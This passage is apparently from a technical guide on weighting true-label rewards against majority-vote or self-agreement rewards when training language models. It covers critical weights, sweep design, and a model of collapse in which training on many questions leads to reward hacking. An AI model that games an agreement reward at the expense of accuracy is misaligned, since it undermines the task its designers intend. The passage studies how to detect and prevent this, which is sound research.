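| 40% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

With a perfect checker and groups of 8, a weight of 0.3 is safe for a model that starts at 30% accuracy but not for one that starts at 20%. It isn't safe for either model with the poorer checker. Rad and colleagues show that if J is below zero, accuracy falls even when the checker supplies the whole reward. In that case, the sweep has no accurate baseline.

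Training length matters because a harmful weight takes time to lower accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found no measurable difference in training accuracy between majority-vote and true-label runs through step 15, so a sweep that stopped there would have found no drop between w = 1 and w = 0. By step 20, the gap between reward and accuracy had grown from 9 to 15 points in the majority-vote run, while it stayed at 9 to 10 points with true labels. Plotting this gap during training can give early warning of a drop in accuracy. According to He and colleagues, rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence consistently raise accuracy at first and lower it later, and the timing depends mainly on the starting model.

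Accuracy declines most slowly in runs just below the critical weight. If the peers are fixed and a false answer's agreement score is 0.2 higher than the true answer's, the critical weight is about 0.17. The false answer then earns 0.14 more than the true one at w = 0.05, but only 0.02 more at w = 0.15. If the size of each update is proportional to this difference, the run at w = 0.15 takes seven times as long to decline by the same amount. A sweep of short runs will therefore place the drop too low, because the runs just below the critical weight won't have had time to decline.

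The mix of questions determines how large the drop can be. If a false answer is the popular one on 10% of questions, following the crowd lowers accuracy by at most 10 points, compared with 40 points if it is popular on 40%. With a 12-point tolerance, a sweep on the first mix could pass at every weight while a sweep on the second fails.

The number of training questions matters too, at least when agreement is the whole reward. As Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, notes, He and colleagues found that training on up to 128 questions was stable, whereas training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding explains this with a model in which each question has its own parameter and all questions share another, such as a general preference for one answer. With N questions, each question's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, but the shared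 one receives signals from all of them. While the model is still unsure of its answers, the shared parameter can amplify an accidental preference until every question gets the same answer. This happens above a critical number of questions,

N = ln(1/δ) / (s² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the accidental preference and s is the strength of the shared parameter. F(a) is how fast a question reinforces its own answer at initial confidence a, and F* is the highest speed that F can reach. With two possible answers and three samples per question, a model that gives its preferred answer with probability p has F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Raising p from 62% to 73% multiplies the critical number by about nine, and above 79% the model predicts no collapse at all.

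Experiments with a small transformer support the mechanism. Collapse disappeared when Ding removed the shared direction and returned when Ding restored it. But the numerical predictions were poor and underestimated how often collapse occurred. A pilot sweep on 100 questions may look safe at weights that fail on the full training set. A designer who changes the model, the checker or the questions should at least repeat the runs on either side of the drop.

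### Starting from different models

A single sweep cannot show whether a drop in accuracy is a real trade-off or a training trap. In the earlier test for a trap, the designer trains a model at a high truth weight until it is accurate, then lowers the weight. The designer can extend this test to the whole sweep by running each weight twice, once from the original model and once from the accurate one. Starting from a separate model instead would introduce other differences.

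In the two-answer example with groups of 8 and a perfect checker, the drop in accuracy occurs at a truth weight of w = 0.34 for a model that starts at 20% accuracy. If training first raises its accuracy to 60%, the model keeps moving toward the right answer at every truth weight, even 0. At weights between 0 and 0.34, a model that starts at 20% therefore gets stuck on the wrong answer, even though the same weight would lead it to the right answer from 60%.

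*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on adapting vision-language models while they are in use, proves that majority voting depends on the starting point in a similar way. As long as the initially most common answer keeps winning the vote, its lead over every other answer never shrinks below its starting size, and a larger initial majority is less likely to lose a vote by chance.

The designer should continue both sets of runs until accuracy levels off. A model that starts out accurate may still be accurate after 100 steps only because it has not had time to decline, especially near the critical weight. The designer should also use enough seeds to distinguish a lasting gap between the two sets from chance variation.
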